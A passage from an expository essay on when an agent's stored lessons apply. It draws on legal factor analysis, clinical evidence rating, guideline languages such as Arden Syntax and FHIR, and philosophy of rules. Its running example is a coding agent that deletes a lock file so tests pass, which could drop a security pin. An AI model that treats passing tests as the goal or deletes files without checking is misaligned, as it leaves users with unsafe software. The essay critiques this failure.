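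A program computed the right answers from the formal definitions, and a model's answer counted as correct only if all of it matched. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All distinctions | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 86 | 22 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100 | 79 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77 | 23 |
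| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 65 | 11 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100 | 30 | 0 |

Some of the fall on the last task comes from the strict scoring. If Qwen3 with reasoning had to judge four distinctions and got each right as often as in the second task, it would score 38%, close to its actual 34%. But GPT-5 would score 72% on the same assumption, higher than its actual score, so it must have had further difficulty combining the steps. In one instance that Zhang and colleagues examined, gpt-oss-120b overlooked a link in the hierarchy, so it missed a factor that could take the place of the distinction and wrongly called the distinction significant.

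Zhang and colleagues also report that models consistently used more reasoning on answers they got wrong. GPT-5 did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more on answers it got right. Harder instances probably need more reasoning and go wrong more often, so this is weak evidence that long reasoning makes answers worse.

All of these models date from 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to current models' abilities. The hardest task is also mechanical, and the researchers' own program solves it perfectly. An agent could run a similar program once it had the factors, but the program can't identify the factors in a messy case.

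Some evidence suggests that even small models pick up this information. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) recorded the internal activations of three open models with up to 8 billion parameters as the models processed short passages, most of which illustrated one of CATO's factors. They then trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the activations. For all 26 factors in all three models, the classifiers almost perfectly ranked passages with the factor above those without it.

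They also broke the activations down into tens of thousands of learned features. A single feature often detected a factor fairly well, but some features detected two factors. In the smallest model, the same feature was best at detecting both "the product can be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant did reverse-engineer it", which a lawyer needs to keep apart.

These results don't show that the models understand the factors. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the activations might reflect little more than vocabulary. The passages were two to four sentences long and written by another language model, whereas real judgments mix many factors with disputed facts. Zhang and Ashley also didn't test whether altering the features changed the models' answers, so they can't tell whether the models use this information.

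### Irrelevant differences, missing precedents and near-copies

Models also need to ignore differences that don't matter. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Two things varied in the materials: whether the precedent supported the conviction, and whether the defendant was sympathetic, although sympathy was legally irrelevant. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent less weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy, as law students had done. This suggests that GPT-4o can ignore an irrelevant difference, but the experiment did not test whether it would notice a relevant one.

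Sometimes no stored case applies. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), models had to identify the authority a court had relied on from a list that did not include it. Most language models chose one anyway, some in more than four out of five such cases. Among a cheaper type of model that outputs probabilities, the most cautious did so in fewer than one in three. Combining the two types halved the strongest language model's wrong citations.

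*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on refund, warranty and similar requests. Each model received a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases nearly identical to the request. The researchers changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of the past cases and measured how often the model approved the request.

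Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 points, although the facts stayed the same. Telling it to decide only from the policy and the facts of the request reduced the effect to 29 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not. An agent built on one of the smaller models could therefore repeat a mistake because its memory recorded it as a success.

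The facts of the past cases affected every model, usually pushing it away from the decision those cases deserved. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. Given similar stays with no hot water at all, or no running water, it refused every time, even though these cases carried no recorded decision. Given stays with trivial complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed sideways, it approved every time. In all six Claude and GPT models, past cases that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 13 to 41 points compared with past cases that deserved denial.

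Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may be distinguishing the request from the past cases and treating whatever it lacks as decisive, whether or not it is under the policy. Alternatively, seeing strong past cases may lead the models to expect more of the request. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

Past cases can make a good model worse. When a keyword search supplied past cases with the correct decisions attached, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with a panel of human annotators 20 points less often than it did with no cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol 15 points less often. The requests were deliberately borderline, and the policy did not directly settle most of them, so some of the disagreements may be reasonable. The researchers also wrote the past cases for the experiment as near-copies of the requests, and a real store would rarely hold three near-copies for every request.

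## The patients a clinical recommendation covers

A doctor who has seen one patient recover after a treatment is in much the same position as the coding agent after its first project. The patient might have recovered anyway, and nobody can tell which of the patient's characteristics mattered. Medical researchers therefore run trials, in which they give a treatment to hundreds or thousands of people and compare them with similar people who go without it. A guideline panel then uses the results to advise doctors about patients who weren't in the trials, so it has to decide which patients the results apply to.

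### Population, intervention, comparison and outcome

Panels usually start by splitting their question into four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). The table shows these parts for dexamethasone, a steroid that doctors use to treat severe covid-19, and for the coding agent's lesson.

| Part | Dexamethasone | Lock-file lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Hospital patients with covid-19 who need oxygen | Projects whose lock file holds old entries that clash with an upgrade |
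| Intervention | Daily dexamethasone for up to ten days | Delete the lock file and reinstall |
| Comparison | The same care without dexamethasone | Leave the lock file alone |
| Outcome | Deaths within four weeks | Whether the tests pass |

The population corresponds to a lesson's applicability conditions, and the intervention corresponds to its advice. The five-part format for lessons has room for the outcome but not for the comparison. The agent compared deleting the lock file only with leaving it alone, so the agent's success is not evidence that deleting the file is better than removing just the old entries.

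A contraindication is an exception to a recommendation, a circumstance in which a patient should not have a treatment even though she belongs to the population the recommendation covers. An allergy to penicillin, for example, rules out the drug even if it would cure the infection. Doctors often learn of contraindications only after a drug is in wide use, because most trials are too small to reveal rare harms.

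### Indirectness and inconsistency

The patients in a trial rarely match a guideline panel's question exactly. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to handle this in GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The panel writes down its target PICO (the patients, intervention, comparison and outcome in its question) and compares it with what the researchers studied. A mismatch in any of the four parts is called indirectness. If the mismatch is likely to change the size of the effect substantially, the panel lowers its certainty rating by one level, or sometimes two.

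The relevant comparison is with the study the researchers carried out, which may differ from the one they planned. If they meant to recruit all kinds of patients but enrolled only low-risk ones, they have direct evidence only about low-risk patients.

Inconsistency, unlike indirectness, means that results vary between studies or groups of patients. If a panel wants to advise elderly people and the trials included both elderly and younger patients, it can compare the two groups to see whether age changes the effect. If nearly all the patients were younger, the panel can't make that comparison and must argue from biology or similar diseases, which Guyatt and colleagues consider less secure. A coding agent that has used a lesson only on small projects faces the same difficulty when it opens a large one.

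Guyatt and colleagues advise panels against marking down evidence just because real patients differ from trial patients in age, ethnicity or other illnesses. Such differences affect almost all evidence, but they seldom change a treatment's relative effect. Even when patients have very different risks, treatment usually changes those risks by about the same proportion.

Suppose a drug cuts deaths by a quarter. It saves 5 in 100 patients with a 20% risk of dying, and 1 in 100 patients with a 4% risk. The relative effect is the same, so the trial's finding holds for both groups. But if the drug also causes serious harm to 2 in 100 patients, it may be worth giving only to the high-risk group. A recommendation can therefore cover fewer patients than the finding behind it.

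Mismatches in the other parts of PICO cause more trouble, according to Guyatt and colleagues:

| Part that differs | Likelihood of a lower rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | The trial enrolled adults, and the patients are children |
| Intervention | Intermediate | Many participants stopped taking the drug |
| Comparison | Substantial | Researchers tested a new drug against an outdated one |
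| Outcome | High | Researchers measured bone density instead of fractures |

A trial of colonoscopy in Norway, Poland and Sweden shows how the same data can be direct evidence for one question and indirect evidence for another. Researchers randomly assigned more than 84,000 people to be invited to screening or not. The invitations cut the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%, but many people ignored them, and in Poland only 33% took part. A health ministry planning a screening programme can use the 18% figure directly. For a patient who has decided to have a colonoscopy, the figure is indirect evidence, because she wants to know how much the procedure itself will reduce her risk. In a separate analysis of the Norwegian participants, that reduction was estimated at 45%, but with a greater risk of bias, presumably because people who accept an invitation differ from those who don't.

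Outcomes are the biggest concern because researchers often measure a surrogate, which stands in for the outcome patients care about. Early trials of some treatments for kidney patients measured calcium and phosphate levels, although the aim was to prevent fractures and heart attacks. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating of the evidence by two levels for this.

Passing tests is also a surrogate, because the coding agent's user wanted software that works and is safe, and the agent checked only the tests. Under GRADE, this is a better reason to doubt the lesson than most differences between projects.

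### Antibodies and heart valves

Two of Guyatt and colleagues' examples show how important it is to know why a treatment works. The first concerns monoclonal antibodies, drugs that neutralised the covid-19 virus by binding to its spike protein. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that sotrovimab, and a combination of casirivimab and imdevimab, reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended both treatments.

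Then the omicron variant spread. Its spike protein was different, and the antibodies neutralised it much less well in laboratory tests. Nobody had run a trial on patients with the new variants, but the panel concluded that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and that the drugs were very unlikely to work. It strongly recommended against them.

The new patients still fitted the description "people with covid-19", but the antibodies could no longer bind to their virus. The antibodies could bind to the earlier patients' virus, so the recommendation had not needed to state that condition. The panel noticed the problem because it knew how the drugs worked, and a laboratory could test binding without waiting for a trial. If a lesson includes the reason it works, its user knows what to recheck when circumstances change.

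The other example concerns patients on dialysis who need a new heart valve. Mechanical valves require long-term treatment with anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting, while bioprosthetic valves, which contain animal tissue, do not. Studies comparing the two valves in dialysis patients provided only very low-certainty evidence about bleeding, one of the main outcomes. A review team therefore turned to five randomised trials that compared warfarin, an anticoagulant, with a placebo in other patients.

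Patients on warfarin bled at 2.99 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). The team lowered its rating of this evidence because it didn't come from dialysis patients, but found it more useful than the poor evidence that did. It still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves lead to more bleeding, partly because the valves are known to differ in their need for anticoagulants. The size of the increase in dialysis patients is much less clear, and their bleeding rate could be two or five times as high rather than three.

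Guyatt and colleagues also expect a drug's side effects to be similar whatever illness it treats, but warn against assuming the same of its benefits. In the lock-file lesson, likewise, reinstalling can change package versions in any project but fixes the tests only where old entries clash with an upgrade. An agent could record that the risk applies almost everywhere and the benefit only where there is such a clash.

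Evidence from related conditions can also mislead, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it led many people to put their hopes in hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin. But Guyatt and colleagues think panels also make the opposite mistake, declaring that there is no evidence about a treatment in children when there is plenty from adults. One panel that found very little evidence on antibiotics for children with pancreatitis used adult studies instead, and acknowledged that the evidence was limited.

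### Recalculating a trial's result for another population

If researchers know a treatment's effect in each group of patients, they can calculate what to expect in a population with a different mix. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study causal inference, worked out when such calculations are valid. Their simplest transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

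Here y is the outcome, x is the treatment, and z is a characteristic such as age group. The term do(x) means that someone assigns the treatment, as in a trial, instead of observing who takes it. P refers to the trial and P\* to the new population. The formula multiplies each group's result in the trial by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the products.

A treatment's benefit is the difference between the results with it and without it, so one can average benefits in the same way. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in young people and 2 points in old people.

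| | Benefit | Share of trial | Share of new population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 10 points | 80% | 20% |
| Old | 2 points | 20% | 80% |
| **Average benefit** | | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = **8.4** | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = **3.6** |

The trial shows a benefit of 8.4 points, but the new population should expect only 3.6.

This calculation assumes that the treatment works equally well for a given age group in both populations, so age must account for every difference between the populations that alters the benefit. The trial must also have included some people from each age group. If it had enrolled only young people, the panel would have no figure for old people and would again have to judge indirectness.

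The assumption can easily fail. Suppose the trial accepted old people only if they were otherwise healthy. Suppose also that most old people in the new population have other diseases, and that the treatment lowers the recovery rate among old people there by 1 point on average. The expected benefit is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2 points, a third of what the formula predicted, and the trial data would not reveal the error.

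An average is also a poor guide to treating one person. Suppose the treatment is worth its side effects only when the benefit exceeds 5 points. A doctor who relied on the average would treat everyone in the trial population, where it is 8.4, and nobody in the new population, where it is 3.6. It would be better to treat only the young, whose benefit exceeds 5 points in both populations. A health service needs the average if it must make one decision for everybody, but a doctor who knows her patient's age can use the benefit for that age group.

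The same goes for an agent that keeps a success rate for each lesson. The rate depends on the mix of projects in which the agent has used the lesson, and will be misleading if that mix changes. It is usually better to find out which projects the lesson works in.

### Patients with several diseases

Trials often leave out the patients doctors most need advice about. *A Digital Tool for Clinical Evidence–Driven Guideline Development* (Mumtaz, McMinn and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review of eligibility for 305 trials of treatments for physical illnesses. In half of these trials, the entry rules excluded over 75% of people with the illness. The rules most often excluded older people and people who had other significant diseases or took other drugs.

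These exclusions can matter even if relative effects are similar across patients, as Guyatt and colleagues say they are. A treatment can work just as well in a patient with several diseases and still be wrong for her, because it worsens another disease or interacts with another drug. Mumtaz and colleagues write that following single-disease recommendations in such patients commonly leads to potentially serious interactions. Trials that exclude these patients also can't show whether the relative effect is the same for them.

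Panels that use GRADE are supposed to consider whether trial results apply to the patients a recommendation covers, but Mumtaz and colleagues observe that panels more often assume this than check it. Mumtaz and colleagues built a tool that uses the records of 1.17 million British patients to show how people who would qualify for a trial differ from those who would not. Three-quarters of the 33,480 patients with gout, for example, were over 64, so a gout trial with an upper age limit of 64 would exclude them on age alone.

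Guideline developers gave positive feedback on the tool. It shows how common each group of patients is, which is one of the two inputs the transport formula needs, but it cannot show how well a treatment works in groups that the trials excluded.

Clinical guidelines have contained little advice on treating patients with more than one disease. *Current Guidelines Have Limited Applicability to Patients with Comorbid Conditions* (Lugtenberg, Burgers and colleagues, 2011) examined 20 guidelines on chronic lung disease, depression, type 2 diabetes and osteoarthritis. Seventeen mentioned that patients may have other diseases, but the 20 guidelines together contained only 59 specific treatment recommendations for such patients, 44 of them in the diabetes guidelines. Most concerned closely related diseases, such as diabetes with heart disease. None covered patients with two or more additional diseases,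 although almost a third of people with a chronic disease have at least three in total.

Most of the recommendations also had weak support. For 43 of the 59, the guideline cited evidence that was not about patients with the additional disease, or did not discuss the evidence's strengths and limitations, or both.

The study may understate how much information about exceptions guidelines contain, because Lugtenberg and colleagues counted a contraindication only if the guideline also gave an alternative treatment. This choice is reasonable if the aim is to measure useful guidance, since a doctor who learns only that her patient can't have the usual drug still has to decide what to prescribe.

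A more recent review suggests that the problem persisted, at least in Canada. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* (Tseng, Brar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,509 recommendations from 18 guidelines on diseases that often occur together. Of the recommendations, 72% concerned a single disease, 72% included no demographic information such as age or sex, and 66% mentioned no health outcome. None of the guidelines was newer than 2018. The review also measured different things from Lugtenberg and colleagues' study, so comparing the two doesn't show whether guidelines had improved.

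A recommendation for one disease may still be right for patients who also have others, and panels could not cover every combination. Mumtaz and colleagues' tool lets users choose among 128 main conditions, which can form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 sets of three. Researchers will never run trials on more than a few of these combinations.

Panels can still record which patients the evidence came from, separately from which patients the recommendation is for. A doctor can then see when her patient would not have qualified for the trials, and watch more closely for harm. An agent's entry could likewise list both the projects where the lesson worked and the conditions under which it should work.

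### Arden Syntax

A doctor can judge whether "patients who need oxygen" describes the person in front of her, but a computer needs a test it can run on the patient's record. Arden Syntax, a language for writing such tests, dates from 1992. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for health data, adopted it in 1999, according to *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* (Afzal, Hussain and colleagues, 2015).

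A program in Arden Syntax consists of modules, each of which holds enough logic for at least one medical decision. A module is divided into labelled slots. HL7's *Arden Syntax 3.0* (2023) defines three that matter most here:

- The evoke slot lists what makes the module active, such as an event, a delay after an event or a fixed time.
- The logic slot tests a condition and concludes true or false.
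- The action slot contains what the computer does if the logic concludes true.

Medexter's *Arden Syntax overview*, a set of teaching slides from a software company, gives an example from intensive care, where staff can easily miss low blood sugar in an unconscious patient. The logic slot tests whether the latest glucose reading is below 50 mg/dl, and if it is, the action slot sends the physician a text message. The evoke slot for such a module could make it run whenever a new glucose reading arrives. Without the logic slot's test, the physician would then get a message after every reading, including normal ones.

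The evoke slot corresponds to a lesson's trigger, the logic slot to its applicability conditions, and the action slot to its advice. Exceptions have no slot of their own, so the module's author has to write them into the logic. Another slot holds citations, which the author can mark as supporting or refuting the logic.

HL7 also has rules for sharing modules between hospitals. A module's validation status can be testing, research, production or expired. "Production" means that a hospital has approved the module for use with patients, and no hospital may pass a module on with that status. The sender also leaves the responsible specialist's name blank. Someone at the borrowing hospital has to validate the module, accept responsibility for it and fill in the name. Agents that share lessons could do the same, so that a lesson one agent has tested is marked untested when another agent receives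 it.

Hospitals need this rule partly because a module's logic uses terms such as "glucose", and each hospital has to link those terms to its own database. *Executing medical logic modules expressed in ArdenML using Drools* (2012) lists the difficulty of making these links as one possible reason Arden Syntax was still not widely used after nearly two decades. The 2023 version of Arden Syntax is meant to reduce this work by letting modules request data through FHIR, a newer HL7 standard for exchanging health records.

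### Triggers and conditions in FHIR

FHIR has its own format for plans of action. In HL7's *Resource PlanDefinition*, each action in a plan can have a trigger, which specifies when to consider the action, and a condition, which specifies whether to take it. The trigger might be a doctor ordering a prescription. The condition is an expression that is true or false for a particular patient.

There are three kinds of condition: applicability, start and stop. When software applies a plan to a patient, it goes through the actions in turn, checking each one's applicability conditions first. If the action applies, the software creates a proposed request, such as a drug order, and copies any start and stop conditions into it. The person or system that asked for the plan then decides whether to carry out the proposed action. The dexamethasone recommendation could have the trigger "a nurse starts the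 patient on oxygen", the applicability condition "the patient has covid-19" and the stop condition "ten days have passed".

A plan can also record when it is meant to be used, when it was last reviewed, and whether it has been retired. These fields give hospitals a standard way to withdraw a recommendation like the one for antibodies, though they would not have helped anyone predict omicron. A lesson in an agent's memory usually has no such fields, so a language model may be given an entry with no sign that it is out of date.

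PROforma, another language for clinical guidelines, separates an action's preconditions from its scheduling constraints, which specify the tasks that must finish before the action can start. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes a system that helped pharmacists monitor patients with high blood pressure. The system could refer a patient urgently only after it had finished deciding whether the case was urgent, and only if the referral's own preconditions were true.

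Turning a written guideline into any of these formats forces people to be precise. When Sutton and colleagues prepared their system, they found several ambiguities in the paper guideline and had to go back to clinicians to resolve them.

### Checking whether staff followed a recommendation

Once a computer can test whether a recommendation applies, it can also check whether staff followed it. Lichtner, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations*, built a system that asks these as two separate questions about each patient. It takes the recommendation's population and intervention from PICO and turns each into a set of criteria. It then finds the patients who meet the population criteria and the patients who meet the intervention criteria. Combining the two answers gives four possibilities:

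| | Patient got the treatment | Patient did not get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation applies** | Staff followed it | Staff may have missed it |
| **Recommendation does not apply** | Possible misapplication | Nothing to check |

The bottom left cell shows only a possible misapplication, because a doctor may have another reason to give the drug. Dexamethasone, for example, also treats severe allergic reactions.

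Lichtner and colleagues tried the system on a recommendation to give dexamethasone to patients with severe or critical covid-19, using anonymised records from the Charité hospital in Berlin. They measured what share of the patients covered by the recommendation had received the treatment between March 2020 and May 2021. In the second wave of the pandemic, more than 70% had received it.

Lichtner and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to patients transferred from other hospitals, where they had already received steroids. Those hospitals had recorded the treatment, so Charité's data made it look as though nobody had followed the recommendation. Timing can also cause false alarms. A doctor who treated a patient before the dexamethasone trial's result was announced could not have followed a recommendation based on it, and Lichtner and colleagues warn that a new guideline can suddenly make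 existing treatment look wrong.

The intensive care doctors who helped design the system wanted to see the patient data behind each judgment, because they knew that hospital records contain errors. The test shows that the two checks are technically feasible for one fairly simple recommendation. Lichtner and colleagues had not yet studied whether the system improves patients' care.

An agent's log could likewise record whether a lesson's conditions were met each time the agent used it, which would help distinguish a misapplied lesson from a faulty one.

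### When the data are missing

In any of these systems, a patient's record may lack the information needed to evaluate a condition. Authors can write conditions for FHIR plans in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), which allows for this. HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* defines three truth values: true, false and null, which means unknown.

But the software must eventually either include a patient or leave her out. HL7's *Using CQL With FHIR* explains that the software treats a criterion that evaluates to null as false, so the result can depend on how the author phrases the condition. Suppose a hospital recommends penicillin only for patients who are not allergic to it, and the record has a yes-or-no field for the allergy.

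| Condition for giving penicillin | Field is "yes" | Field is "no" | Field is blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy = false | Not met | Met | Null, so not met |
| Allergy is not true | Not met | Met | Met |

The two phrasings mean the same thing in ordinary English, but they produce opposite results when the field is blank. HL7 recommends "is not true" for a field that marks a prescription as prohibited, because a doctor writing an ordinary prescription would normally leave it blank. But a blank allergy field may mean that nobody asked the patient, in which case "is not true" would allow penicillin without anyone checking for an allergy. The author has to know what a blank usually means and which mistake would do more harm.

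Saying that the software treats null as false is also slightly misleading. ivan_zapreev, in *I would avoid this comparison "null is not equivalent to false"*, a comment on HL7's issue tracker, points out that a record with a missing duration fails both the condition "at least 120 days" and the condition "less than 120 days". If the first result were false, the second would be true. Suppose a hospital recommends one dose for patients with good kidney function and a lower dose for those below a threshold. A patient with no kidney test would fail both conditions, so the software would recommend neither dose. Unless somebody has written a third rule for missing tests, her doctor would see no recommendation and no explanation.

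Exceptions are riskier still if an author writes them as the absence of a record. HL7 distinguishes between no evidence that something happened and a record that it did not happen. For example, a search for patients who have not had drugs to prevent blood clots can look for patients with no record of such drugs, including those whose records are incomplete. It can instead look for patients whose doctor recorded withholding the drugs for a medical reason. HL7 says that a statement that something did not happen counts as documentation only if it includes a reason.

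CATO had a separate factor for cases where no security measures were taken, which served the same purpose. The coding agent could record "no security pin (checked the project's history)" instead of leaving the exceptions blank.

Null doesn't help when the computer can't detect that data is missing. HL7 gives the example of a condition that uses two years of blood tests for diabetes. If a hospital sends only one year of results, the service that evaluates the condition has no general way to tell. It may find no abnormal test and return a wrong answer instead of null. The same problem arose with the patients who arrived at Charité after steroid treatment elsewhere, because their records looked complete.

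Software can at least check for gaps that its designers anticipated. Medexter's *Arden Syntax basics* shows a module that checks whether a value is present before it acts. PROforma goes further with a type of task called an enquiry, which asks a person for the missing data. Seeking the missing information is often the best option for a coding agent too. If it can't tell whether a lock file contains a security pin, it can search the project's history or ask the maintainer before it deletes anything.

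## Whether a lesson's conditions can ever be fully listed

A coding agent can ask a maintainer about security pins only if it already knows that pins matter. Its lock-file lesson may have other exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. AI researchers, lawyers and philosophers have each given reasons to think that no list of conditions can be complete. Put together, their argument runs:

1. A lesson rests on a finite number of episodes.
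2. Those episodes fit many different scopes.
3. Whatever conditions one lists, some new circumstance could make the advice wrong while all of them hold.
4. Therefore, nobody can list conditions that guarantee that the advice is sound.

An agent learns a lesson from a finite number of episodes. If those episodes fit many possible scopes, the agent can't tell from experience alone which list of conditions is right. Any list will also be incomplete, however much the agent knows, if new circumstances can always interfere.

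### Many scopes for the same episodes

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The father's example alone doesn't settle whether the boy must use the same hand, move at the same speed, or put his hat under the seat.

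More examples would help, but they can't rule out every alternative. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that any emerald first examined after that date will be blue.

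A lesson's scope can change at a certain date. The trials that led the World Health Organization to recommend antibody treatments for covid-19 fitted the rule "these drugs help people with covid-19". They also fitted "these drugs help people with covid-19 until a variant with a different spike protein spreads", which turned out to be correct.

### Circumstances nobody listed

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the term "qualification problem" for the difficulty of listing every condition for an action. His paper *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Somebody will still think of another condition even after so many have been added that the rule is almost impossible to apply.

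McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two. The cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since the puzzle doesn't rule out a bridge. When told there isn't one, the solver suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. The solver is then shown the intended solution and objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

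In the rowboat example, everyone understands the conditions, but the action can still fail. Hart raised a different problem, which is that people may have all the facts without knowing whether a condition is true. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra, and he says that invention and nature continually produce new variants.

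In his later chapter, Hart traces the problem to two human limitations. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and as a result their aims are partly undecided. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they may never have considered whether to give up a little quiet so that children could use electric toy cars. Likewise, a user who asks a coding agent to make the tests pass may not have decided how much security risk is acceptable, and the agent can't settle that by inspecting the lock file.

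The legal scholar Lon Fuller replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) with the example of a working military truck that people want to put in the park as a war memorial. As Schauer explains in *Vehicles in the Park* (2008), the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought one couldn't tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, even a condition that is clearly met may not settle whether a rule applies.

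Hart described rules as having an "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains how Waismann distinguished it from vagueness. We can make a vague word like "tall" precise by choosing a height. But suppose someone found a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. Nobody could have written the definition of gold to settle whether it was gold, because nobody knew where the doubt would arise.

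Hart also made a practical point, which *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* argues was his main one. Lawmakers who fix a rule's meaning in advance settle future cases "in the dark", so it is often better to leave a question open until somebody can see what is at stake.

### What background knowledge can rule out

The best reply to the second premise is that reasoners know much more than their episodes contain. Hart's boy knows roughly what adults care about in church, so he won't worry about which hand to use. If the coding agent knows that eight of the ten features it logged can't matter, it has 4 candidate sets of conditions left instead of 1,024. A domain theory as complete as the one STRIPS had would leave only one set.

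Goodman answered that people prefer "green" to "grue" because they have used "green" in far more predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* notes that this describes how people choose their terms but doesn't ultimately justify the choice. Relying on habit may be enough for everyday purposes, but it works poorly when the world changes, as it did with omicron.

Background knowledge can also answer the third premise, but only in a closed world. Hart accepts that rules could cover every case if the world had a finite number of features and people knew all of them and every way they could combine. Chess is such a world, and so are most planning problems that researchers set for computers.

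Hart adds that people can anticipate circumstances better in some areas of life than in others. A law against killing works because few circumstances outweigh the importance of life, and lawmakers can list exceptions such as self-defence. They can't list everything that "take reasonable care" requires, because the right precautions depend on too many things. Some of an agent's lessons, such as "don't publish a password", are like the law against killing and need few exceptions. But whether to follow "delete the lock file" depends on what each project uses the file for.

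### Rules that end in "unless"

McCarthy's solution was to stop trying to list everything. His rule is that one can cross a river by boat unless something prevents it. A lock-file lesson in this form would be:

- If the lock file holds old entries that clash with an upgrade, and nothing about the project is abnormal, delete the file and reinstall.
- If someone is using the file to hold a package at a safe release, the project is abnormal.

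The agent then assumes that a project is normal unless the facts it has imply otherwise. McCarthy called this kind of assumption circumscription. In ordinary logic, adding a fact never invalidates a proof, but here the agent withdraws its conclusion when it learns about a security pin. The agent can later add other kinds of abnormality without changing the first line.

McCarthy says that the sentence "a boat works unless something prevents it" is useful because it suggests making a plan that involves the boat. One might object that it means only that a boat works unless it doesn't, and McCarthy admits that, taken literally, it conveys no information. Hart also defends open-ended rules: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." If a man breaks a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill, it doesn't follow that he was never bound by a rule about promises.

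This is a good answer to the demand for a complete list, but it makes the agent depend on what it notices. In its second project, the agent didn't know about the pin, so it would have assumed the project was normal and deleted the file. McCarthy recognises this risk. He says that one can safely assume there is no bridge in a puzzle, but a person at a real river should treat this as a guess and may want to look around first.

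In *Possible Worlds and the Qualification Problem*, Ginsberg and Smith instead link each action to general constraints that could block it. A coding agent might have the constraint "no package may move to a release with a known security hole" and check it before any action that changes package versions. The check would catch a dangerous reinstall even if nobody had listed security pins as an exception. Somebody still has to think of the constraints, but one constraint can replace many exceptions.

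### Keeping the source case

Another reply is that an incomplete list does less harm if the agent can correct it later. To do that, the agent needs both the lesson and a record of the original episode, such as a copy of the lock file it deleted.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested what happens when agents repeatedly compress records of past tasks into general advice. The researchers used only records that should have been helpful, such as records of tasks the agent had already solved or tasks supplied with correct solutions. The memory still became less useful as the compression continued. One reason was that the agents left out the conditions under which their lessons applied, so the advice became too general and interfered with neighbouring tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, compressed memory got worse as it grew, while the raw records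 remained reliable.

The agent in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) rewrites its notes and procedures as it learns but leaves the history of what happened unchanged, so it can reconsider earlier conclusions. However, the history is limited by the quality of the original recording, and the agent usually discovers a missing condition after the omission has caused some harm.

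These replies don't refute the argument's conclusion for most real work. But the conclusion rules out only a guarantee, and people and agents routinely act sensibly without one.

### Two kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock studied reasons that support a conclusion without proving it. In *Justification and Defeat* (1994), he distinguishes two kinds of consideration that can defeat such a reason. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion in this case. For example, if an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts this reason, but doesn't suggest that the object is any other colour. If a reliable friend has seen the object in daylight and says it is white, her report rebuts the conclusion.

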